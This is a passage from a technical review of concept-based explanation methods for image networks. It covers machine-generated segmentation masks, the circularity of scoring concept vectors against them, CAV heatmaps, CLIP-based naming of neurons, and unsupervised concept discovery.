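*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the closest match to Network Dissection, a method that builds on the logical formulas described earlier. The user supplies a list of concepts, and a segmentation model called CAT-Seg labels each pixel with the most likely concept from the list. The method then searches for formulas as it would with human-annotated masks.

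They used ADE images to compare the two kinds of mask on 512 channels of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. As in La Rosa's earlier work, they searched for a separate formula for each of five activation ranges.

| Activation range | IoU with human masks | IoU with machine masks | Labels in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
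| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The similar IoUs are not enough to support La Rosa and Gilpin's conclusion that machine masks do not noticeably reduce the quality of the explanations. Each formula is scored by its overlap with the same masks used to find it, so the IoUs in the machine column would be just as high if CAT-Seg had consistently swapped the names of two objects. The last column is more informative. Nearly half the labels changed in the range of strongest activations, which are usually the most informative about a channel.

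Some of these changes are harmless. One channel was labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with machine masks, but both names probably refer to the same kind of device. Others are mistakes, such as upright tanks that CAT-Seg labelled as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin sorted the mismatched concepts by how often they occurred together in the images that matched the explanation. About 12 per cent of all concepts differed mainly in how finely the two sources divide things, while 19 per cent had mismatches that occurred together in fewer than half of those images, if at all. In some of these cases, the channel seemed to respond to a visual pattern that the list had no name for.

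Requiring every pixel to take a name from the list also causes errors. If the list contains "horse" but not "zebra", zebra pixels must get a wrong label. SAM 3 avoids this because it can return nothing.

Machine masks are most useful where no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin also examined a network that identifies bird species. When they used human-labelled ADE images, some of its channels matched "pool table" and "car", which don't help explain how the network classifies birds. Machine masks on bird photographs let the formulas use species, colours and parts of birds. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the relevance of these explanations at 4.3 on average, compared with 1.5 for those based on ADE. Much of this gain must come from the switch to bird photographs, but the machine masks made that switch possible.

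A user can also add a missing concept after looking at the results. For example, one channel's label was a list of words for brand names. La Rosa and Gilpin added shops and shop windows to the list, which raised the IoU. This is convenient, but the user loses the advantage of choosing the concept before seeing what the network does.

Other methods use the masks without naming a concept first. *Explain Any Concept* (2023), by Sun, Ma and colleagues, used SAM's regions as the concepts for explaining a prediction. Testing many combinations of regions on the original network would be slow, so they fitted a simpler substitute model for each input and calculated the explanation from that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) repeats a warning that the method could be misapplied to medical images, using unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

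*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a framework that looks for patterns across many images. It uses SAM to divide each image into regions, keeps those that cover at least 1 per cent of the image, runs each one through the network, and groups regions with similar activations. HU-MCD passes each region's mask through the layers along with the image, so that most of what lies outside the region does not affect the activations. Earlier methods filled that area with a plain colour, which could itself affect the activations. The contributions of the groups, plus a remainder for everything they leave out, add up exactly to the class score.

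HU-MCD is unsupervised, so a badly drawn region can give it a poor candidate concept but not a mislabeled one. In the supervised pipeline, the mask defines the concept, so an error in the mask is also an error in the definition.

Some researchers use machine-made masks to build or train a network instead of examining a finished one. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) feeds SAM's regions and automatic concept scores into a classifier that computes its answer from concepts. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) deals with networks that learn new classes in stages, which can stay accurate on old classes while coming to rely on the background. A language model lists visual features for each class, such as "curved beak", and SAM 3 outlines them in stored training images. An extra loss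 term then trains the network to rely on the outlined areas. Because this training changes the network, the method is not a post-hoc explanation.

Elisha and colleagues report that their method tolerates imprecise masks, but that isn't evidence that concept vectors do too. Their method merges all of a class's features into one region, so marking a beak as a head makes no difference. They also judge the network partly by its accuracy on human-labelled classes, which would reveal damage from bad masks. A researcher who tests a concept vector against machine-made masks treats those masks as correct, so the test can't reveal their errors.

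### Good outlines of the wrong thing

A mask can follow an object's edges perfectly and still have the wrong name. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this error. They took photographs that already had masks and used AI models to change one property of the masked object or its surroundings, while keeping the object's outline. Human reviewers accepted only 2,146 of the 48,423 edited images. Each accepted image is paired with a phrase that fits the object and a misleading one.

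| What changed | Example | Phrase that fits | Misleading phrase | SAM 3 returned a mask for the misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | A suitcase painted like a giraffe | suitcase | giraffe | 10.3% |
| Surroundings | A teddy bear in snow | teddy bear | polar bear | 7.9% |
| Material | An aeroplane shape made of cloud | cloud | real airplane | 66.3% |

Across all images, the figure was 21.2 per cent, and the mask nearly always covered the edited object. Material changes were by far the hardest. In 38 per cent of those images, SAM 3 outlined the object for the misleading phrase but not for the correct one.

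These rates come from images designed to mislead, so they don't apply to ordinary photographs. The material result also depends on how people use words. Another edit turned a dove into crystal, with "living dove" as the misleading phrase. Many people would call a crystal dove a dove, and a model built for simple noun phrases may give little weight to "living". But a concept vector fitted to such masks would represent dove shapes of any material.

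For a pedestrian detector, a segmentation model that also marks puppets as people could hide the confusion between people and puppets that Schwalbe and colleagues found, because the confusion would match the model's masks.

The choice of model makes a large difference. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a text-guided detector with SAM 2, returned masks for 94.5 per cent of the misleading phrases. When Liang and colleagues added a system based on GPT-5.5 to check SAM 3's output, the rate fell from 66.3 to 29.2 per cent for changed materials but rose from 7.9 to 12.0 per cent for changed surroundings.

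There is less evidence on textures and parts. The painted suitcases show that SAM 3 seldom mistakes a patterned object for the animal, but they don't show that it can outline the giraffe pattern when prompted for it. La Rosa and Gilpin single out patterns as something segmentation models need to handle better. Carion and colleagues note that a user who prompts with "fish" but wants only the tails has to change the phrase, because examples of tails can't narrow it down. Their main scores don't show how accurate the masks for "tail" would be.

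Specialised fields remain difficult. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on RF100-VL, a benchmark that includes domains with technical vocabulary, which they consider outside the model's current scope. It scored 15.2 for drawing boxes around objects without further training, and 36.5 after fine-tuning with ten examples. A dermatologist's term such as "irregular vascular structures" is at least as technical, so doctors would probably still have to label some examples for training and others to check the result.

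### How mask errors reach the score

Suppose a concept fills 100 pixels of an image, and a segmentation model's mask covers 80 of them plus 20 pixels of background. One concept vector outlines the true concept exactly, and another reproduces the model's mask exactly.

| Vector | IoU with the machine mask | IoU with a correct human mask |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the true concept | 80/120 = 0.67 | 1 |
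| Copies the machine mask | 1 | 80/120 = 0.67 |

A researcher who has only the machine masks would prefer the wrong vector.

The kind of error determines whether training finds the wrong vector. If the segmentation model misses a random fifth of the concept's pixels in each image and adds random bits of background, the network's activations don't predict where the mistakes will be, so no vector can learn to reproduce them. At positions that show the concept, 80 per cent of the training labels are correct, so a vector trained with cross-entropy learns to output about 0.8 there, well above the cut-off of 0.5. With enough images, it recovers the true concept, but its IoU measured against the faulty masks is only about 0.67, which makes it look worse than it is.

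Systematic errors have the opposite effect. If the segmentation model always includes the shadow under a car, and the layer responds to shadows, training will give weight to the channels that respond to them. The resulting vector represents "car and shadow" and gets a high score. Adding more images with the same error only makes the vector fit the shadows better.

Small errors along mask edges matter less than either example suggests. One cell in the last feature maps of ResNet-50 corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, so a boundary that is off by three pixels changes little at that layer.

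Objects that the segmentation model misses are a more serious problem. If it misses distant pedestrians, it labels them as background in both the training and test data, so a detector's score doesn't drop when it misses them too. The two models are more likely to miss the same objects if they were trained on similar images.

Comparing two segmentation models can expose some of these errors, but only if the models are different enough. La Rosa and Gilpin tried six models. Two were trained on COCO and used the same underlying image network, and their average IoUs in the strongest activation range were almost identical (0.064 and 0.065). The other four scored between 0.075 and 0.082. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that the first two drew the same masks, though similar averages don't prove it. Agreement between such closely related models would be weak evidence that either is right.

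### The circularity objection

If the same segmentation model makes both the training masks and the test masks, a high IoU shows that the tested network's activations contain the information needed to predict that model's masks. It supports a claim about the concept people have in mind only to the extent that the masks match people's judgments of where the concept appears.

F never learned from G's masks, so recovering them from F's activations in new images with a simple rule still shows that the two models have something in common. This could be the human concept of a dog, or a concept that also includes toy dogs and dog statues.

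If we know how well G agrees with people, we can put a lower limit on the vector's agreement with them. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so going directly from the vector's mask to the human mask can't be further than going by way of the machine mask. It follows that, on the same images,

IoU(vector, human) ≥ IoU(vector, machine) + IoU(machine, human) − 1

If both terms on the right are 0.9, the vector's IoU with the human masks must be at least 0.8. But concept vectors rarely score that well. In Mikriukov and colleagues' comparison, Net2Vec's average IoUs on COCO were between 0.33 and 0.56. If the vector's IoU with the machine masks is 0.5 and the machine masks' IoU with the human ones is 0.8, the guaranteed minimum is 0.3, which a trivial mask could reach for a large concept. If both are 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

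The better answer to the objection is to measure the left-hand side directly, by fitting the vector to thousands of machine masks and testing it on a smaller set that people have drawn. At the published annotation times, drawing 100 test masks for one concept takes about three and a half hours, including finding the objects. In the example above, the right vector would score higher on this test.

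The annotators should draw these masks without seeing the machine's version, since people who only accept or reject a proposed outline may miss a plausible mistake. Existing test sets should also be checked for machine-drawn masks. Carion and colleagues' benchmark includes some masks that SAM 2 drew from boxes, and these are less suitable for this purpose. The human-labeled set should also contain images without the concept, to catch false alarms, and enough of the rare cases that matter, such as distant pedestrians.

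Human masks are also an imperfect standard, because people often differ over what a phrase covers or where an object ends, as the estimated human score of 72.8 on the SAM 3 benchmark shows. A vector that has an imperfect IoU with one person's masks might still match them at least as well as a second person's masks would.

None of these works compares concept vectors fitted to human masks with vectors fitted to machine masks. La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison is the closest, but it covers only the labels of single channels. It found that 44 per cent of labels changed, which doesn't show how much fitted vectors would change, because a label can flip when two concepts have nearly equal scores, while a vector would usually shift only a little. One could test this directly on COCO, which already has human masks, by fitting one vector to those masks and another to SAM 3's masks of the same images,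 then scoring both on held-out human masks.

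## Explanations that do without concept masks

A researcher can also avoid masks by computing a heatmap from a CAV, describing the concept in words, or letting an algorithm find patterns and naming them afterwards. These methods still depend on someone's judgement of what counts as the concept, and mistakes in that judgement can be harder to spot than a badly drawn outline.

### Heatmaps from image-level labels

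A CAV contains enough information to map where a concept appears, although the TCAV score doesn't show this. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) makes this map in four steps.

1. Subtract the mean activations of random images from those of the concept images. The result is the CAV, as in Pahde and colleagues' difference of means.
2. Average the CAV over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
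3. At each position in a new image, multiply each channel's activation by its weight, add up the products and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Rescale the totals so that 0 is a typical strong response in the random images and 1 is a typical strong response in the concept images.

Suppose a layer has two channels with weights 2 and −1. A position with activations (3, 1) gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and one with (1, 4) gets 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which is set to 0. If the typical strong responses are 1 for random images and 6 for concept images, the first position's score is rescaled to (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8.

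Net2Vec also computes a weighted sum of channels at each position, but it learns the weights from masks. Here, the weights come from whole images, so if every picture of a wheel shows a car on a road, the map may highlight the road.

The shared scale in step 4 matters when the concept is absent. De Santis and colleagues also tried rescaling each map by its own lowest and highest values, but a user would then have seen wheels in almost every picture. For the two concepts the network had learned, the average map value on images without the concept was between 0.27 and 0.44 with this rescaling, compared with less than 0.003 on the shared scale.

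The method also estimates how much the concept contributes to a class score in a single image. It follows the class's logit as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, credits each activation with its share of the change, and adds up the shares that match both the concept's channels and its map. When a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. To check these estimates, the researchers removed each concept's direction from the activations for 49 concept-class pairs. Removing concepts with higher estimated contributions generally lowered the class score more.

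### Checking the heatmaps

Measuring whether a heatmap is in the right place requires masks for the test images. De Santis and colleagues got them without labelling by hand, by pasting a coloured square with a letter onto photographs: Z for zebras, T for taxis and C for cucumbers. A program placed each square, so its exact position was already known.

In a network trained only on tagged photographs, soft IoU, which counts a map value of 0.8 as eight tenths of a pixel, averaged 0.43 for C and 0.45 for T over three layers. A second error measure suggests that the maps were strong inside the squares, so the modest IoU is probably due mostly to the maps extending past the squares' edges.

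For Z, the soft IoU was correctly 0, because the network had learned to classify any image without a T or a C as a zebra and so didn't need to recognise the Z. The map stayed blank even though the letter was visible, which shows that the method depends on what the network detects. But bright squares are easy to locate, and the test doesn't show how well the maps would locate a wheel on a car.

An earlier method hides parts of the image. In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) moved a black patch of 30 × 30 pixels across artificial images containing ten kinds of small shape or line, and mapped how the concept classifier's score changed. The top 2 per cent of each map covered 68 per cent of the concept's mask on average, but the best IoU was only 0.26. If both figures come from the same network, about 70 per cent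 of the marked area lay outside the masks. Part of this was unavoidable, because the maps always marked 2 per cent of the image, however small the shape.

In this experiment, the network with the best maps had the least accurate concept classifiers, with an average accuracy of 73 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for VGG16. Lucieri and colleagues describe the opposite trend in their text, so the table may contain an error. If the table is right, a concept classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its map.

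The maps were most useful on celebrity portraits, which had no masks. In a network that classified the portraits by gender, the classifier for "sideburns" was more than 80 per cent accurate, but its maps highlighted beards in general. The network also sometimes confused hats with baldness. An auditor could find mistakes like these by looking at a few maps, though smaller errors, such as including the tyre's shadow in "wheel", are easy to miss.

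These explanations still need image-level labels, but the labels need not be perfect. When De Santis and colleagues added 30 random pictures to 30 examples of a concept, the concept's estimated contribution rose only slightly. This makes sense because the mean of the mixed set lies about halfway between the concept mean and the random mean. Subtracting the random mean therefore gives a vector that is half as long as the one from the clean examples but points in the same direction. If the 30 added pictures all showed roads instead, the direction would change.

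### Scoring images against a phrase

For six concepts, including "pews" and "fresco", De Santis and colleagues generated pictures instead of collecting photographs. They gave each concept's name to an image generator, which produced 200 pictures of each, and removed the faulty ones by hand. Other methods use the name without making pictures.

These methods rely on CLIP, a model with one part that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors. Its developers trained the two parts together on captioned images, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "a photo of a wheel" serves as a score for how well the phrase fits the image.

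*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses these scores to name channels. It scores every image in an unlabelled collection against every phrase in a list, and records each channel's average activation for the same images. Each channel gets the phrase whose scores best match its activations. In this four-image example, the channel would get "wheel".

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
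| Channel's average activation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| CLIP score for "wheel" | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CLIP score for "dog" | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The list of phrases can be much longer than Broden's, since adding a phrase takes no labelling. But averaging the activation map discards the location of the activity. If most pictures of wheels also show cars, the scores for "wheel" and "car" rise and fall together, and the channel's name depends on small differences between them. Network Dissection can separate the two because its masks mark the wheel within the car.

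CLIP's training captions replace the concept labels. People usually captioned pictures without listing every part, so a score for "wheel" reflects what tends to appear in photographs whose captions include that word.

### Carrying a phrase into another network

A phrase's CLIP vector can't serve directly as a CAV for another network, because the two networks' activations have different lengths and meanings. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, learn a linear map between them. They run the same ImageNet pictures through both networks and choose the matrix W and vector b that minimise the average of

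‖Wᵀh(x) + b − c(x)‖²

where h(x) is the tested network's activations for image x and c(x) is CLIP's vector for the same image. This step uses no labels. A new image's mapped activations can then be compared with the vector t for any phrase:

t · (Wᵀh + b) = (Wt) · h + t · b

The vector Wt therefore works like a CAV, and one fitted map gives such a vector for every phrase. Moayeri and colleagues use cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the mapped activations, so their ranking of images can differ slightly from the ranking Wt gives.

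In a check on RIVAL10, a dataset with labelled attributes, an image with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the mapped networks classified images more accurately than CLIP, especially by colour. CLIP was not given the test images in these comparisons, so the information must have come from the tested networks' own activations.

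A single map for all concepts minimises the average error over ImageNet, so a feature that appears in few pictures has little influence on the fit. The map could lose a signal that the network represents clearly, and the phrase describing it would then seem to have no counterpart in the network.

*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song et al., 2024) instead fits a separate vector for each concept. It takes the 500 images with the highest CLIP scores for the concept's phrase and the 500 with the lowest, then trains a vector v in the tested network so that its cosine similarity to each image's activations matches the image's CLIP score.

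This works badly at first because the similarities in the two networks have different ranges. The solution is to rescale each CLIP score s:

s′ = (s − μ_CLIP)/σ_CLIP × σ_target + μ_target

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each network's similarities. Suppose CLIP's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the tested network's similarities have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.26 is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 0.70.

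The table shows how accurately the vectors detected 468 Broden concepts in new images, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV from labelled images | 68.9% | 71.3% | 65.4% |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.0% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| LG-CAV without rescaling | 67.2% | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| LG-CAV with rescaling | 74.9% | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| Full LG-CAV | 77.5% | 76.5% | 70.5% |

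The full version averages several wordings of the phrase and gives more weight to some of the images. Rescaling made the largest difference.

In this test, the ordinary CAVs and LG-CAV trained on the same twenty labelled images, ten with the concept and ten without, but LG-CAV also had CLIP's help. The results therefore show how much CLIP helps when labels are few, which is useful to know for rare concepts, but not that text can replace labelled images.

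Huang and colleagues used descriptions of 40 ImageNet classes to test vectors trained without labels. For each description, they took the 50 test images that CLIP scored highest and counted how many were among the 100 that the new vector scored highest. The average was between 73 and 86 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random vectors. But CLIP supplied both the training scores and the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with CLIP and is open to the same circularity objection as machine-made masks.

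Most of their tests used the last layer before classification, where the activations no longer have positions. In an earlier layer, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 71.0 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 70.5 to 60.8 per cent for ViT-B. This lower accuracy is a drawback for turning a text-derived vector into a map, which De Santis and colleagues suggest as future work, because a map needs activations that still have positions.

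### Finding patterns first and naming them later

An auditor who doesn't know which phrases to test can start from the network's activations. ACE, a method from 2019, cuts images of one class into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations, treating each group as a candidate concept.

ACE cuts images by their pixels, so it may split something the network treats as a whole. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues use the activation maps to decide where to cut. For each image, they group similar maps, average each group and crop the image around the most active area of each average map. This gives three to eight patches per image.

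The next step is non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for a small set of patterns that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce every patch's activations. Neither the patterns nor the amounts can be negative. The 50 patches that contain the most of a pattern represent its concept. The program discards patterns whose patches are too dissimilar and merges patterns whose CAVs have a cosine similarity above 0.85.

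For the class "cheeseburger", the method found that fries and salad were important, although neither is part of a cheeseburger. In another case, a network classified a photograph of a volcano as a traffic light. The most important pattern came from pictures of traffic lights hanging from cables, and its map highlighted power lines in the photograph. Few people would have thought to test "cables" as a concept for the traffic light class.

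Bianchi and colleagues also asked people to match an example image to one of three groups of patches. The 216 participants whose answers counted scored 95 per cent with the new method and 69 per cent with CRAFT, which crops square patches without regard to the activations. The merging step probably explains part of the difference, because it removes near-duplicates that would make the choice harder. Participants only had to judge whether the patches looked alike and didn't have to name the patterns, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed on names.

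Another way to find patterns is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few of them for any one input. *Visual-TCAV* describes this approach as promising for vision but notes that the directions often leave out concepts that matter for the task.

Recent versions learn a common set of directions for several networks, so that direction 512, for example, should stand for the same concept in each, though the number doesn't name that concept. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that these methods align only the numbering, and that each network keeps its own version of the concept.

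This process relies on human judgement at several points. Bianchi and colleagues set the thresholds for discarding and merging by looking at examples. For the class "volcano", the program merged two patterns that both showed clouds and smoke, which would not help someone who wants to know whether the network can tell them apart. A person then has to look at the patches and decide what they show. Bianchi and colleagues suggest automating the naming with Text-to-Concept, which would rely on CLIP instead of that person's judgement.

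### Testing names with generated images

*CoSy* tests a channel's name by generating images of the named concept and measuring whether the channel responds to them more strongly than to a varied set of control photographs.

Across all possible pairs of one generated image and one control image, the main score is the share in which the generated image has the higher activation. If two generated images have activations of 3.5 and 5, and four control images have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the generated image has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the score is 0.875. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

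The researchers first tried this on output neurons, whose correct names are the network's classes. The correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The researchers then tested 50 neurons from a late layer in each of several networks.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
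| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO, objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN writes descriptions with an image-to-text model, while INVERT chooses from a dataset's labels by how well a neuron's activations separate images with each label from images without it. INVERT has an advantage in this comparison because it selects names using the same kind of score. MILAN may be at a disadvantage because its descriptions, such as "white areas", are often difficult to turn into pictures. Even so, CLIP-Dissect's high scores are good evidence that its names for late-layer neurons usually describe something those neurons respond to. All the methods did worse in early layers, where simple patterns are hard to put into words.

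The test is better at catching wrong names than names that are too narrow. Suppose a channel responds to all dogs and its label is "poodle". Generated poodles would activate it more than nearly all the control images, so the name would get an excellent score. Similarly, a channel for cars could pass as a "wheel" channel if the generator draws most wheels attached to cars. Pictures of other dogs, or of wheels lying on the ground, would test these names better.

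### Looking for wheels in a detector

An auditor might want to know whether a car detector registers wheels, and where. The approaches to answering this need different labels and tend to fail in different ways.

| Approach | What someone has to supply | What it shows about location | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec's segmentation variant | Outlines of wheels | A predicted mask | Marks similar things in images without wheels |
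| Heatmap from a CAV | Pictures with and without wheels | A heatmap | Highlights cars or roads |
| Phrase and CLIP | The word "wheel" | Nothing without a further step | Follows the associations in CLIP's training captions |
| Finding patterns first | A name for each pattern | Patches or a heatmap | Finds no separate pattern for wheels, or gets the wrong name |

Almost every street photograph with a wheel also shows a car and a road, so an auditor who uses image-level labels would need negative examples that show cars with their wheels hidden, or positive examples cropped closely around the wheels. To crop them, somebody has to draw boxes around the wheels, which takes less work than outlining them but still labels their location. A text-derived vector gives the auditor less control, since they can reword the phrase but can't easily change what CLIP associates with it.

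The approaches also differ in what a negative result means. If the heatmap is blank, the detector may not register wheels, or the CAV may represent something else. If the phrase has no clear counterpart, the mapping from CLIP may have lost the signal. A search for patterns that finds no wheels is the weakest evidence that the detector doesn't register them, because the procedure doesn't look for wheels specifically. A low IoU from Net2Vec is also ambiguous, but the auditor can use the masks to see which wheels were missed and whether they were small, distant or partly hidden.

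An auditor with little time could first make a heatmap from a few dozen pictures, and draw outlines only if the map seems to follow the wheels.
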